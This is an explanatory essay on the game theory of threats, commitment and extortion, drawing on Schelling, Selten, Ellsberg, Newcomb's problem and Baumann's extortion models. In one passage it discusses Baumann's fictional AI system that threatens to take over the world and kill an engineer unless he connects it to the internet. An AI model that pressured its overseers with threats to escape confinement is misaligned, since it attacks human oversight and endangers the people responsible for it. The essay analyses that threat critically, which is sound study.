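# When it pays to threaten: commitment, targets that give in and targets that refuse

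## Threats, commitments and the decision theories involved

A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm someone unless that person does what the speaker wants. Kidnappers, trade unions, litigants and nuclear powers all make threats. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so making one is a gamble that the target will give in. Whether the target gives in depends partly on how it makes decisions. Game theory and decision theory are both relevant here. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and decision theory is the study of what makes a single agent's choice rational.

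In November 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, an essay about voters who punish the party they prefer. It included a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work includes an alternative to the standard theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky holds that a sensible target does not reward threats, so a sensible threatener does not make them. But he wrote that threats "can make good decision-theoretic sense" against an agent that is bad at decision theory, such as one that would hand over all of a disputed sum to somebody with a doomsday device.

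### Threats, warnings, promises and trades

People use "threat" to mean several different things. Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, picked out the kind in which someone declares that he will do something he would plainly rather not do if the time came. A driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to give way is making this kind of threat, because ramming would wreck his own car too. From here on, a threat means an announcement, made to change what the target does, that the threatener will do something that would leave both worse off if the target doesn't comply.

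A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. In a 1950s textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had tied threats to the idea "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". Schelling disagreed, and he seems to be right. A threat to smash an old car with a new one can work if the owner of the old car believes it, since he only has to compare losing his car with getting out of the way.

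A speaker gives a warning when he tells the target about something he would want to do anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because calling the police suits him. If he says he will shoot but would hate to, he is making a threat. But as Schelling points out, if someone first arranges things so that he will have to carry out his threat, and only then tells the target, he is giving a warning, because he is reporting a fact about his own incentives.

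A promise is a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. A borrower who promises to repay a loan gives the lender the power to sue, which is no pleasure to the borrower later on but is the reason why the lender parts with the money. Threats very often need a promise to go with them. In one of Schelling's numerical examples the target ends up with 1 if it defies the threatener and takes the punishment, and with 0 if it complies and the threatener then does as he likes. A threat alone achieves nothing here, because compliance is the worse deal. It works only once the threatener also promises to treat a compliant target well, which raises the 0 to a 4. (A blackmailer who will publish whether or not he gets his money has the same problem.)

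A salesman who will supply a holiday only if the customer pays makes a conditional proposal with the same logical form as a robber's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* distinguishes the two by the baseline, the outcome against which one judges whether a proposal makes somebody worse off. People do not normally receive free holidays, so a customer who declines has lost nothing. They do normally walk home unharmed, so a victim who refuses the robber and is hurt ends up worse off. This test is harder to apply when people disagree about what is normal.

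### Why a costly threat needs a commitment

An agent's best reply is the act that gives it the highest payoff, taking what the other side does as fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's plan is a best reply to the other players' plans. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that the basic reason to care about Nash equilibria is that if everybody expected any other pattern of play, at least one player would do better by departing from it, which would make the expectation wrong.

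A small game of Schelling's shows why a bare threat can fail. The target moves first, and either defies the threatener or complies. If it defies him, he can let the matter go, which leaves the target with 2 and him with 1, or he can punish, which leaves both with 0. If the target complies, it gets 1 and the threatener gets more than 1. The threatener prefers compliance, so he announces that he will punish defiance. But once the target has defied him, punishing gives him 0 and letting the matter go gives him 1, so his best reply is to let it go. The target can work this out in advance, so it defies him and gets 2, as it would have without the announcement.

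A threat lacks credibility if the target does not believe that the threatener would carry it out. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick made credibility one of his conditions for coercion.

Nash equilibrium on its own does not rule out threats that the threatener would not carry out. Suppose the threatener plans to punish defiance and accept compliance, and the target plans to comply. Complying is the target's best reply, because it yields 1 and being punished yields 0. The threatener's plan is also a best reply, because he never has to punish a target who complies. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the threatener would not punish if the target defied him. Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test, subgame perfection, which Econlib's entry on him dates to 1965. A plan passes only if it is still a best reply at every point where the player might have to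 act, including points that the game never reaches when both players follow their plans. "Punish defiance" fails because punishing is not the threatener's best reply once the target has defied him. Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize that Selten shared, called threats of this kind "often empty", since the player has no interest in carrying them out when the occasion arises.

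The threatener can make the threat credible through a commitment, a step that makes a later act certain or likely even if the agent would then prefer not to do it. In the game above, suppose the threatener arranges to lose more than 1 if he lets defiance go. Letting it go would then leave him with less than 0, so punishing, which leaves him with 0, becomes his best reply. The target now faces a choice between 0 and 1, and it complies. The threatener neither punishes anyone nor incurs the penalty. A driver who wants the right of way can likewise commit himself by speeding up until he can no longer stop. Schelling drew the slightly paradoxical conclusion that the more certain it is that a threatener would carry out his threat, the less likely he is to have to. That holds only if the target understands the situation and is free to respond to it. If the target has misread the situation or already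 committed itself to defiance, both sides end up with 0.

(Selten's test and Schelling's commitments belong together historically as well. Myerson finds that Selten, in a paper of 1964, credited Schelling with raising the question of how people bind themselves to threats and promises, a question that the game theory of the time had assumed away.)

Yudkowsky's argument also relies on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a responder one offer, with no haggling, on how to split a sum such as $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

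A responder who vows to refuse $1 is in much the same position as the threatener above. Refusing would cost it a dollar, so the vow is not credible by Selten's test. But the test assumes that once the offer arrives, the responder will consider only what it can still gain, and not every theory of rational choice requires this.

### Three decision theories and one pair of boxes

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing you do now will change what is in the boxes.

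Nearly everyone in the debate agrees on the general recipe. For each available act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total:

expected value of act *a* = Σ value(*o*) × P(*o* given *a*), summed over the outcomes *o*.

The quarrel is about the word "given". Suppose, to have some numbers, that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

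Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given an act, so an agent following it picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If you learned that you had taken one box, you would expect $990,000 on average, because there would be a 99% chance that it held a million dollars. If you learned that you had taken both, you would expect only $11,000, because the opaque box would probably be empty. The EDT agent therefore takes one box.

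Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects from now on have the highest expected value. The agent treats whatever its act cannot influence as fixed, including the contents of the box. Let *q* be the probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the agent should take both.

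Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of proposals that includes functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). An LDT agent treats itself as setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The predictor's forecast was in effect based on the same procedure, so if the procedure yields "take one box", the forecast was very probably "one box" too. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

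So far EDT and LDT agree. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a guide that argues for LDT, separates them by making the second box transparent as well. The predictor now fills that box only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind even when you see the million. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because it already knows the money is there and leaving the $1,000 would no longer be evidence of anything good. A CDT agent takes both for its usual reason. An LDT agent compares whole policies, meaning rules for what to do on each thing it might see. If its policy were to take both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor would almost certainly have left the second box empty, so the LDT agent leaves the $1,000. A target that has just received a threat is in a similar position, since it already knows the bad news, and the open question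 is whether it should choose an act for that moment or follow the policy that does best overall.

The usual argument against EDT helps explain why CDT became the academic standard. Arbital itself gives this argument, using an invented example in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. You meet a cat that a vet has certified free of the parasite. Stroking it cannot infect anyone, but it would be evidence that you are already infected, so an agent that judges its acts by what they are evidence of might not stroke the cat. Most decision theorists conclude that you should, and CDT gives that answer directly.

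CDT still has more than a few defenders. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers roughly a hundred questions, including one on Newcomb's problem. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of those who answered it favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among specialists in decision theory the split was 73% to 21%, though there were only 48 of them. CDT recommends taking two boxes, but a philosopher can favour that answer without endorsing CDT.

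This affects how to read "bad at decision theory". Someone who takes both boxes and gets only $1,000 has a reply when asked why they aren't rich: the predictor chose to reward irrational people, and given what was already in the boxes, taking both was the better choice. A target that gives in to a threat can reply in the same way, since the threatener was already committed and giving in was better than suffering the harm. Calling such a target flawed adopts the threatener's view, in which "flawed" means little more than "will give in". Yudkowsky thinks the target has also made a mistake, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument. LDT, the theory he supports, is also incomplete. According to Arbital, its supporters can calculate what follows from "my procedure yields this" only in special cases.

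A CDT agent that expects more threats may also refuse to pay, because it can see that paying now would hurt its reputation and cause it trouble later. Yudkowsky allows for this in the same reply to Alexander, where he says that a CDT agent that wants a reputation for acting like an LDT agent is good enough for the analysis.

### Two meanings of "non-updating"

The term "non-updating", meaning that an agent does not adjust, fits two kinds of target that a threatener should treat in opposite ways, so it does not identify the ideal victim of a threat.

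One kind of target gives in to threats and keeps giving in, however many new threats this attracts. Alexander's essay gives the ordinary reason most politicians don't behave this way. A candidate who gave one group special treatment for conspicuously betraying her could expect every other group to try the same thing straight away. A target that never learns this lesson is well worth threatening repeatedly.

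A target that refuses does not change its conduct when threatened. Yudkowsky compares it to a rock, and asks whether the threatener would still bother to do the harmful thing if the target were one. Schelling's examples of those immune to threats include dogs, small children, fanatics and martyrs. Threatening any of these gains nothing, and a threatener who has committed himself beforehand must then either carry out a punishment that leaves him worse off or accept whatever penalty he set for backing down.

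The name "updateless decision theory" adds to the confusion because it can suggest an agent that doesn't take in new information. An updateless agent notices and understands a threat, and it can still respond to an ordinary offer of trade. It picks the policy that looks best across all the situations it might have faced, including those in which nobody threatens it because nobody expects it to give in, rather than only comparing giving in with suffering the harm once the threat has arrived. If that policy is to refuse, the agent may look very much like the rock from the outside.

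Appearing unmoved by threats helps a target only if the threatener learns of it before committing. Schelling advised potential victims to show disbelief or obstinacy before then, since "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat that its maker can no longer withdraw.

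## When a threat is worth making

A threatener who has committed himself cannot change his mind if the target refuses, so he has to work out beforehand whether the gamble is a good one. Suppose he gains *g* if the target pays, loses *c* if it refuses and he carries out the threat, and spends *k* on setting the threat up in either case. If the target pays with probability *p*, the threat is worth on average

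*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *k*.

Making the threat is better than doing nothing if this comes to more than zero, which happens when

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*g* + *c*).

The harm to the target enters this formula only indirectly, because a target with more to lose is more likely to pay. The formula also implies that if setting up the threat costs as much as the threatener stands to gain, the threat isn't worth making even against a target who is certain to pay.

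### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it would cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. Baumann leaves out set-up costs, so *k* is zero, and Alice should make the threat if she thinks *p*, the probability that Bob pays, is more than 500/1,500, or one-third.

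Bob has to estimate a different probability, the chance that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Paying costs him $1,000 for certain, and refusing costs him $10,000 multiplied by that chance. A case-by-case target decides only after the threat arrives and compares the costs that remain. If Bob is this kind of target, he pays when he puts the chance above 10%. The threshold is higher if he doubts that paying will help. If he thinks there is an even chance that Alice will take the $1,000 and press the button anyway, paying costs him $5,500 on average, and he should pay only if he thinks she is more than 55% likely to press it when he refuses.

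Changes to the example can move these thresholds a long way:

| Version of the example | Alice gains on average if Bob's chance of paying is above | Bob pays if he puts the chance of punishment above |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 33% | 10% |
| Alice spends $100 on preparations | 40% | 10% |
| Pressing the button costs Alice $5,000 | 83% | 10% |
| Alice demands only $10 | 98% | 0.1% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 5% | 90% |

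The more Alice demands, the less likely Bob is to agree, but a small demand hardly makes up for her risk of having to press the button. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser describes the same tradeoff for states, which run a greater risk of war when they demand larger concessions.

The best demand may be one that the target often refuses. Suppose Alice doesn't know how likely Bob thinks she is to carry out her threat, and treats every estimate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A demand of $1,000 would then succeed 90% of the time and earn her $850 on average. Her most profitable demand would be $4,750, which earns about $2,256 on average even though Bob refuses it 47.5% of the time. So a threatener who often has to carry out his threats has not necessarily miscalculated.

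Baumann's companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, uses three ratios instead of probabilities. His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if each ratio falls on the right side of 1. The threatener's possible gain divided by the possible loss should be above 1, and for Alice it is 2. The cost of paying divided by what paying would save the target should be below 1, and for Bob it is 1/9. The harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener should be above 1, and in this case it is 20.

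The conditions on gain and on the cost of paying require both thresholds to be below 50%. That is a reasonable guide, but a threat can be worth making even when a threshold is higher. With a $5,000 button, Alice's ratio of gain to loss is only 0.2, yet she would still make $400 on average by threatening somebody who was 90% likely to pay.

The condition that the threat should hurt the target more than the threatener is harder to defend. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, rejects the common claim that a credible threat has to do this, and the payoff condition gives no support to the claim either. Suppose Alice wants a document that is worth $100 to Bob and $2,000 to her, and that pressing her button would cost her $1,000 and him only $500. She still needs *p* to be above one third, and he gives up the document if he thinks she is more than 20% likely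 to press it, although pressing it would hurt her twice as much as him. (If the target pays in money, this condition adds nothing, because it follows from the other two.)

### Ellsberg's critical risk

Bob's 10% is an example of what Daniel Ellsberg called the critical risk. Ellsberg was an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. In March 1959 he gave a lecture in Boston that the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, reprinted in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*. He described coercion as a game in which the victim either resists or complies and the threatener either accepts the result or punishes. The critical risk is the probability of punishment at which the victim would be equally badly off resisting or complying:

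critical risk = cost of complying / cost of resisting and being punished,

where resisting without punishment counts as costing nothing. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, gives an example in which complying costs 20 and punishment costs 100, so the victim should comply if the chance of punishment is above one fifth.

The payoff condition depends on the threatener's estimate of *p*, the chance that the target gives in. Ellsberg's threshold, the critical risk, applies to the target's own estimate of the chance of punishment. A case-by-case target gives in if that estimate is above its critical risk. The threatener can therefore increase *p* for such a target by making the punishment seem more likely or by lowering the critical risk, which he can do by asking for less or threatening something worse.

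Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used the idea to explain why American threats worked in one crisis and failed in another. In 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. The Soviet leaders could do so without endangering their regime, and President Kennedy had privately told them that American missiles would soon leave Turkey, so they had fairly little to lose by complying. They also had good reason to expect an attack if they refused, because the American public and its allies supported Kennedy and an air strike looked capable of destroying the missiles quickly. In 1964 and 1965 the United States tried to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Ellsberg judged that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been, that the risk it perceived was much lower, and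 that American policy could do very little to change either.

This explanation is plausible, but Ellsberg wrote it after both outcomes were known, and nobody had measured any of these probabilities. Well-informed people could disagree wildly about them. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had argued for an air strike on Cuba, afterwards called Kennedy's approach a "hundred-to-one shot" that had happened to work. Ellsberg had conceded in his lecture that successful blackmail is an art, because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates.

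The same calculation applies even when nobody is demanding anything. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked how likely an American nuclear attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. Striking first would be bad for them, though not as bad as waiting and being struck. This threshold, the critical risk, is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first, with both losses measured against living in peace. A blackmailer wants his victim's critical risk to be low, but the United States should want the Soviet critical risk to be high, so that a false alarm would not be enough to start a war.

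### Bluffing

Ellsberg's lecture described a bank robbery from December 1958. A "little old lady" handed a teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. When police caught her at a second robbery, the glass contained tap water. Tim Harford points out in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) that throwing acid would have gained her nothing and lengthened her prison sentence, so a quick-thinking teller might have refused.

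She was bluffing, which means making a threat without intending to carry it out. A bluffer never pays *c*. If the target pays a bluffer with probability *b*, the bluff is worth *bg* − *k*, so it is worth making whenever *b* is above *k*/*g*. A note and a glass of water cost almost nothing, and a robber who uses them can do well even if few tellers pay. (This leaves out the risk of arrest, which she ran whether the acid was real or not.)

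Targets are less likely to pay if they suspect a bluff. Suppose Bob would pay with probability 60% if Alice were visibly committed. The committed threat would then earn her 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $500, or $400 on average. A bluff would earn more than that if Bob was still more than 40% likely to pay. In general, bluffing is better if the threatener loses less in payments from targets who doubt the threat than she saves by not punishing those who refuse. A threatener who expects to make more threats also has to consider how being caught bluffing would affect her reputation.

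Targets who decide case by case can have reason to pay even when most threats are bluffs. Bob's critical risk is 10%, so if he cannot tell bluffs from real threats, he should pay even if almost nine in ten are bluffs. The teller's critical risk was probably lower, since the money wasn't his and the punishment would have been horrible. Harford adds that small doubts about a threatener's rationality can be enough to make a threat work, and the teller had reason to doubt the rationality of an elderly woman robbing a bank. But if more than nine threats in ten were bluffs, Bob would stop paying anyone, and Alice would lose money on her real threats because other people had bluffed.

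A refusing target, which has a policy of not paying however much paying would save it in a single case, gives committed threateners a strong reason to leave it alone, because they lose *c* each time it refuses. A bluffer loses only the cost of setting up. If sending everybody the same bluff is cheaper than finding out who refuses, refusing targets will keep receiving bluffs, but these will do them little harm.

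### What raises the cost of a threat

If other people react when Alice presses the button, the $500 she loses by pressing it is only part of *c*. Baumann gives Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to retaliate, pressing her button costs Alice $2,500, so the threat is worth making only if he is more than 71% likely to pay. Retaliating also raises Bob's possible loss to $11,000, so his critical risk falls slightly to 9%. The prospect of retaliation therefore makes Alice less willing to threaten Bob, though it makes him slightly more inclined to pay if she does.

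Bob could go further and punish any threat, even one that Alice does not carry out. She would then lose $2,000 on top of the $500 whether or not he paid, so the loss is part of *k*. Because it exceeds the $1,000 she is demanding, the threat would not be worthwhile however likely he was to pay. But punishing her would cost Bob $1,000, as much as paying her would, so his counter-threat also has a credibility problem. Baumann thinks people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion, but offers this only as an impression.

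Real blackmailers face a version of this problem. According to Harford, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner pointed out that a blackmail victim who has committed no crime can threaten to go to the police. Once the blackmailer has published the secret, the victim has nothing left to lose by reporting him, so the risk of prison is part of *c*. If the victim goes to the police at once, publishing the secret afterwards would only lengthen the blackmailer's sentence.

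Lost trade works similarly. Suppose Alice earns $300 from trading with Bob. If he stops trading with her only when she presses the button, *c* rises to $800 and her threshold rises to 44%. If he stops trading with anyone who threatens him, whether or not he pays, the $300 is added to *k* instead and her threshold is 53%.

Carrying out the threat may also make other people less willing to cooperate with Alice. If that costs her $1,000, *c* is $1,500 and the threshold is 60%. But it could also help her, because people may fear her more and take her next threat more seriously. Baumann gives the example of mafia members, who can gain respect and authority by carrying out threats. If the gain in reputation were worth more than $500 to Alice, she would want to press the button once Bob had refused, and her announcement would be a warning rather than a threat. Baumann expects the effects on reputation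 to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he calls this far from clear.

The target's reputation matters too. If paying Alice would lead three other people to demand $1,000 each from Bob, and he would pay them too, then paying her costs him $4,000 in total and his critical risk is 40%. So even a CDT agent can refuse a demand that would be cheap to pay on its own.

Some of Baumann's other factors reduce *g*. If Bob could pretend to comply half the time without Alice finding out, she would gain only $500 on average when he seemed to give in, and her threshold would rise to 50%. Bob could also hold his wealth in a form that she can't use. Baumann imagines that he has a PhD instead of money, and that her button would annul the degree and wipe his memory of it. This might be terrible for Bob, but he has nothing to offer Alice in return for not pressing the button.

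The number of targets matters too. Suppose ten people have $1,000 each, and Alice will press a button that ruins them all unless they all pay her $100 each. Each may hope that she will relent if the others pay, and each has reason to worry that his own payment will be wasted. Even if each is 90% likely to pay, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten pay is only 35%. If she returns the money when anyone refuses, this is barely above the one-third that she needs. Baumann suggests that a target might gain by splitting itself up in this way, though he isn't confident. If Alice could instead threaten the ten separately and they did not help one another, splitting up would probably leave them worse off. Baumann mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a possible example.

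Several threateners may also compete for the same target, as in an auction, each making a worse threat than the last. The target cannot satisfy all of them, so someone is more likely to carry out a threat. But giving in to one also becomes less attractive, because the target would still have to deal with the others, and Baumann tentatively concludes that such auctions would not work very well.

Baumann also applies his factors to a fictional case in which an AI system wants an engineer to connect it to the internet. The system says that if the engineer refuses, it will find another way to take over the world and then kill him. It has a great deal to gain and little to lose, so even a small chance that he gives in would make the threat worthwhile. The threat's weakness is credibility, because once the system had taken over, it would have no reason to punish him. If the engineer can shut the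 system down, it has a lot to lose by threatening him, and Baumann thinks the threat clearly fails.

### When the threatener cannot tell who will pay

A threatener often faces strangers, only some of whom would pay. As before, Alice gains $1,000 from each target who pays and loses $500 punishing each one who refuses. Suppose 20 out of 100 targets would pay. If she threatens all of them, she collects $20,000 and spends $40,000 punishing the 80 who refuse, so she loses $20,000 overall. If she can't tell which targets would pay, she should threaten none of them.

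Now suppose 80% of payers but only 10% of refusers show a visible sign. Among the 100 targets, 16 payers and 8 refusers show it, so two thirds of the people with the sign would pay. If Alice threatens only them, she collects $16,000, spends $4,000 and profits by $12,000. She also destroys $80,000 belonging to the eight refusers.

A less reliable sign would also work. Alice breaks even with one payer for every two refusers, and she starts with one for every four. Any sign more than twice as common among payers as among refusers is therefore enough, if it costs little to observe.

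In his reply in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Yudkowsky suggests a sign of this kind: anyone who offers you $1 of the $10 in the ultimatum game would probably also hand over the whole $10 if you had a doomsday device. The idea is that someone who makes such an offer expects others to accept anything better than nothing, and so presumably would do the same. This is a guess, since people might make low offers out of greed and still refuse to give in to threats.

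Payers gain by passing as refusers. If they learned to hide the sign until only 20% of them showed it, four payers and eight refusers would still have it, and Alice would no longer profit from threatening those twelve. Refusers gain if Alice can recognise them, because she then has no reason to threaten them. The eight refusers she punished in the example suffered only because they looked like payers.

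Whether refusers are harmed by being imitated depends on how common payers are. Suppose refusers wear a badge and payers learn to copy it perfectly, so that Alice can't tell the two apart. If only 20% of people are payers, she threatens nobody, as she would if there were no badges, and the refusers lose nothing. If half are payers, threatening all 100 people earns her $50,000 from the payers and costs her $25,000 to punish the refusers. She will therefore threaten everyone and punish the 50 refusers, who would have been safe if payers had not been able to copy the badge.

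The claim that threats are pointless against a target that is good at decision theory assumes that the threatener responds to that particular target's policy. A threatener who cannot observe that policy has to respond to the average policy of everyone who looks similar, and a single refuser has little influence on the average.

Yudkowsky describes how a responder should treat unfair offers in the ultimatum game. He adds in brackets that things get more complicated if you are "part of a partially exploitable population" and the opponent is testing whether it can exploit you, but he does not try to solve that case. The same difficulty applies to threats.

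Threats can be profitable even when few people pay and nothing identifies them beforehand, because a first round of threats reveals who they are. If Alice threatened 100 strangers once, she would lose $20,000 but learn which 20 of them pay. She would spend $40,000 punishing the 80 who refused and not threaten them again. If each of the 20 payers paid three times in all, she would collect $60,000 and make a profit of $20,000.

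## Binding oneself to carry out a threat

The calculations about Alice and Bob were based on the assumption that Alice could commit herself to pressing her button if Bob refused. To do that, she needs a method that Bob can see and understand.

### Schelling's devices and how they fail

The most direct method is to make backing down impossible. Schelling mentions striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 192 trains. A driver could brake faster than the strikers could get out of the way, so it was up to him to prevent a disaster. Schelling suggests that the driver set the train to a slow speed, climb down in full view, walk through the station and get back on when the engine catches up with him. Once he has climbed down, only the strikers can prevent a disaster. They could defeat this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away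 the key, but the driver would have to hear about it before he left the cab, because afterwards nobody could stop the train.

A threatener can also keep the option of backing down but attach a penalty to it. Schelling gives the example of a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and loses $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. However, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Betting with many people at once makes it harder for the seller to get the bets cancelled.

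The penalty also has to be large enough, which for Alice means more than $500. In one of Schelling's examples, one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to make his threat believable and the other needs more than 4. If the only penalty available is 3.5, only the first can make a believable threat.

Another method is to hand the decision to somebody who would want to carry out the threat. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. In Schelling's numerical example, a player gets 1 if he keeps the final move and 5 if he hands it irrevocably to a third party with different interests, or 3 if he has to pay the third party himself. The method fails if the threatener can still call his agent off, since the target will expect him to. It also fails if the target can reach the agent and make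 him a better offer. An agent whom nobody can call off will punish the target even if the threatener has since discovered that the threat was a mistake.

Threateners can stake their reputations too. Schelling quotes a history of India on the Bhats and Chárans, bards who carried bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. If anyone approached the bullion, they threatened to gash their own limbs, and in the last resort to stab themselves in the heart or behead a child of their own. Their caste's standing depended on keeping their word, and they reportedly always did.

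Staking one's reputation on a threat doesn't make it more believable if nobody can tell whether it was carried out. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not settled what each country would have received otherwise, so nobody could have checked whether it had punished anyone. Schelling thought this made the threat implausible. He suggested dividing large threats into small ones. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe than a threat to stop it altogether, and the first few cuts show that more will follow.

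Cutting off communication is the easiest way to commit oneself. When a couple are arguing on the telephone about where to meet for dinner, one of them can win by naming a restaurant and hanging up. Likewise, firms that use a collection agency don't hear their debtors' pleas. The danger is that the other side may do the same. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each bound by his letter as soon as he signs it. If the letters cross, both writers are committed to incompatible demands and there is no deal.

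Once a threat has failed, both sides would be better off if the threatener could get out of it. A loophole, such as ambiguity about what counted as defiance, would help. But if the target can see the loophole beforehand, it has less reason to believe the threat. Anything Alice does to make her threat more convincing therefore also makes it harder to escape if Bob refuses.

### What a commitment gains

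Game theorists study the value of commitment in leadership games, where one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and always chooses a best reply. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that when the leader can commit to probabilities as well as to definite acts, his equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as his Nash equilibrium payoffs in the same game without commitment.

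Part of the reason is that the leader can always commit to whatever he would have played in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy will still be a best reply. But the follower may have several best replies and may choose one that the leader dislikes, which is why the theorem compares sets of payoffs.

A threat is a commitment to a reaction, such as "punish defiance and accept compliance". In the small game at the start, the target gets 1 if it complies. If it defies, it gets 2 if the threatener does nothing and 0 if he punishes it. Its critical risk is therefore one half, so the threatener does not have to make punishment certain and can make compliance the target's best reply by committing to punish defiance with a probability of 51%.

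All this depends on the follower choosing a best reply. If the target in that game refuses whatever happens, the threatener receives only 0.49 on average with the 51% commitment, compared with 1 without a commitment. The theorem shows that committing pays against a case-by-case target that sees the commitment, but it gives no reason to expect any particular target to be of that kind.

### When the target may misread the commitment

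The follower in a leadership game sees the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the leader loses the whole advantage if the follower has a slight chance of seeing the move wrongly. His example, which Turocy (2016) reproduces in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, has the payoffs below. The leader's payoff comes first, and the names of the moves are simplified.

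| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower move at the same time, the leader does better by being moderate, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore resists, and both get 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader should be aggressive, because the follower then yields and the leader gets 5.

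Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If it is certain that the leader will be aggressive, it will treat any sign of moderation as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader can get 6 by being moderate, so the follower was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader is moderate, the follower resists whatever it sees, and both get 4.

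A threatener whose device costs money faces the same temptation. If Bob were sure that Alice had wired up her button, he would pay without checking the wiring, so Alice could save money by not installing it. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the problem to followers who can see the leader's move perfectly but must give up a small part of their payoff to look. In many standard games, fully rational players then get the same payoffs as if the move had been invisible.

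In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium that comes close to full commitment when the error is small. With a 1% error, the leader is aggressive 99% of the time, and the follower yields whenever it sees aggression and 49% of the time when it sees moderation. The leader then averages about 4.99, a hundredth of a point less than without the noise. Turocy calculates that a high-commitment equilibrium exists if the follower sees the correct move at least 75% of the time.

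There are then several equilibria, and theory alone does not determine which one people will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens favour the one with high commitment. But *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example (1997)* compared various processes by which players might learn or imitate one another, and only one process always led to that equilibrium. In typical cases the players ended up without commitment, even when the noise was vanishingly small.

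Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tried a similar game on 120 economics students, half of them leaders and half followers. Each student played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. The number of leaders out of 20 who made the aggressive move changed as follows:

| Chance that the follower saw the wrong move | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
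| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With experience, leaders in both noisy versions moved towards commitment, the opposite of what Bagwell's argument predicts. This is good evidence that a little noise does not destroy the advantage of commitment in practice, although the stakes were small and nobody made threats. In the version without noise, two followers departed from their best replies in the second round, giving up money to punish aggressive leaders, and one of them did so in every later round. This happened even though Huck and Müller had chosen the payoffs so that fairness would matter little.

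### Reputation instead of a device

A threatener who expects to make more threats may not need a commitment device, because punishing one target could frighten the next. Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that this idea is hard to justify. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible rival in each, one after another. If the rival stays out, the store gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, the store can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

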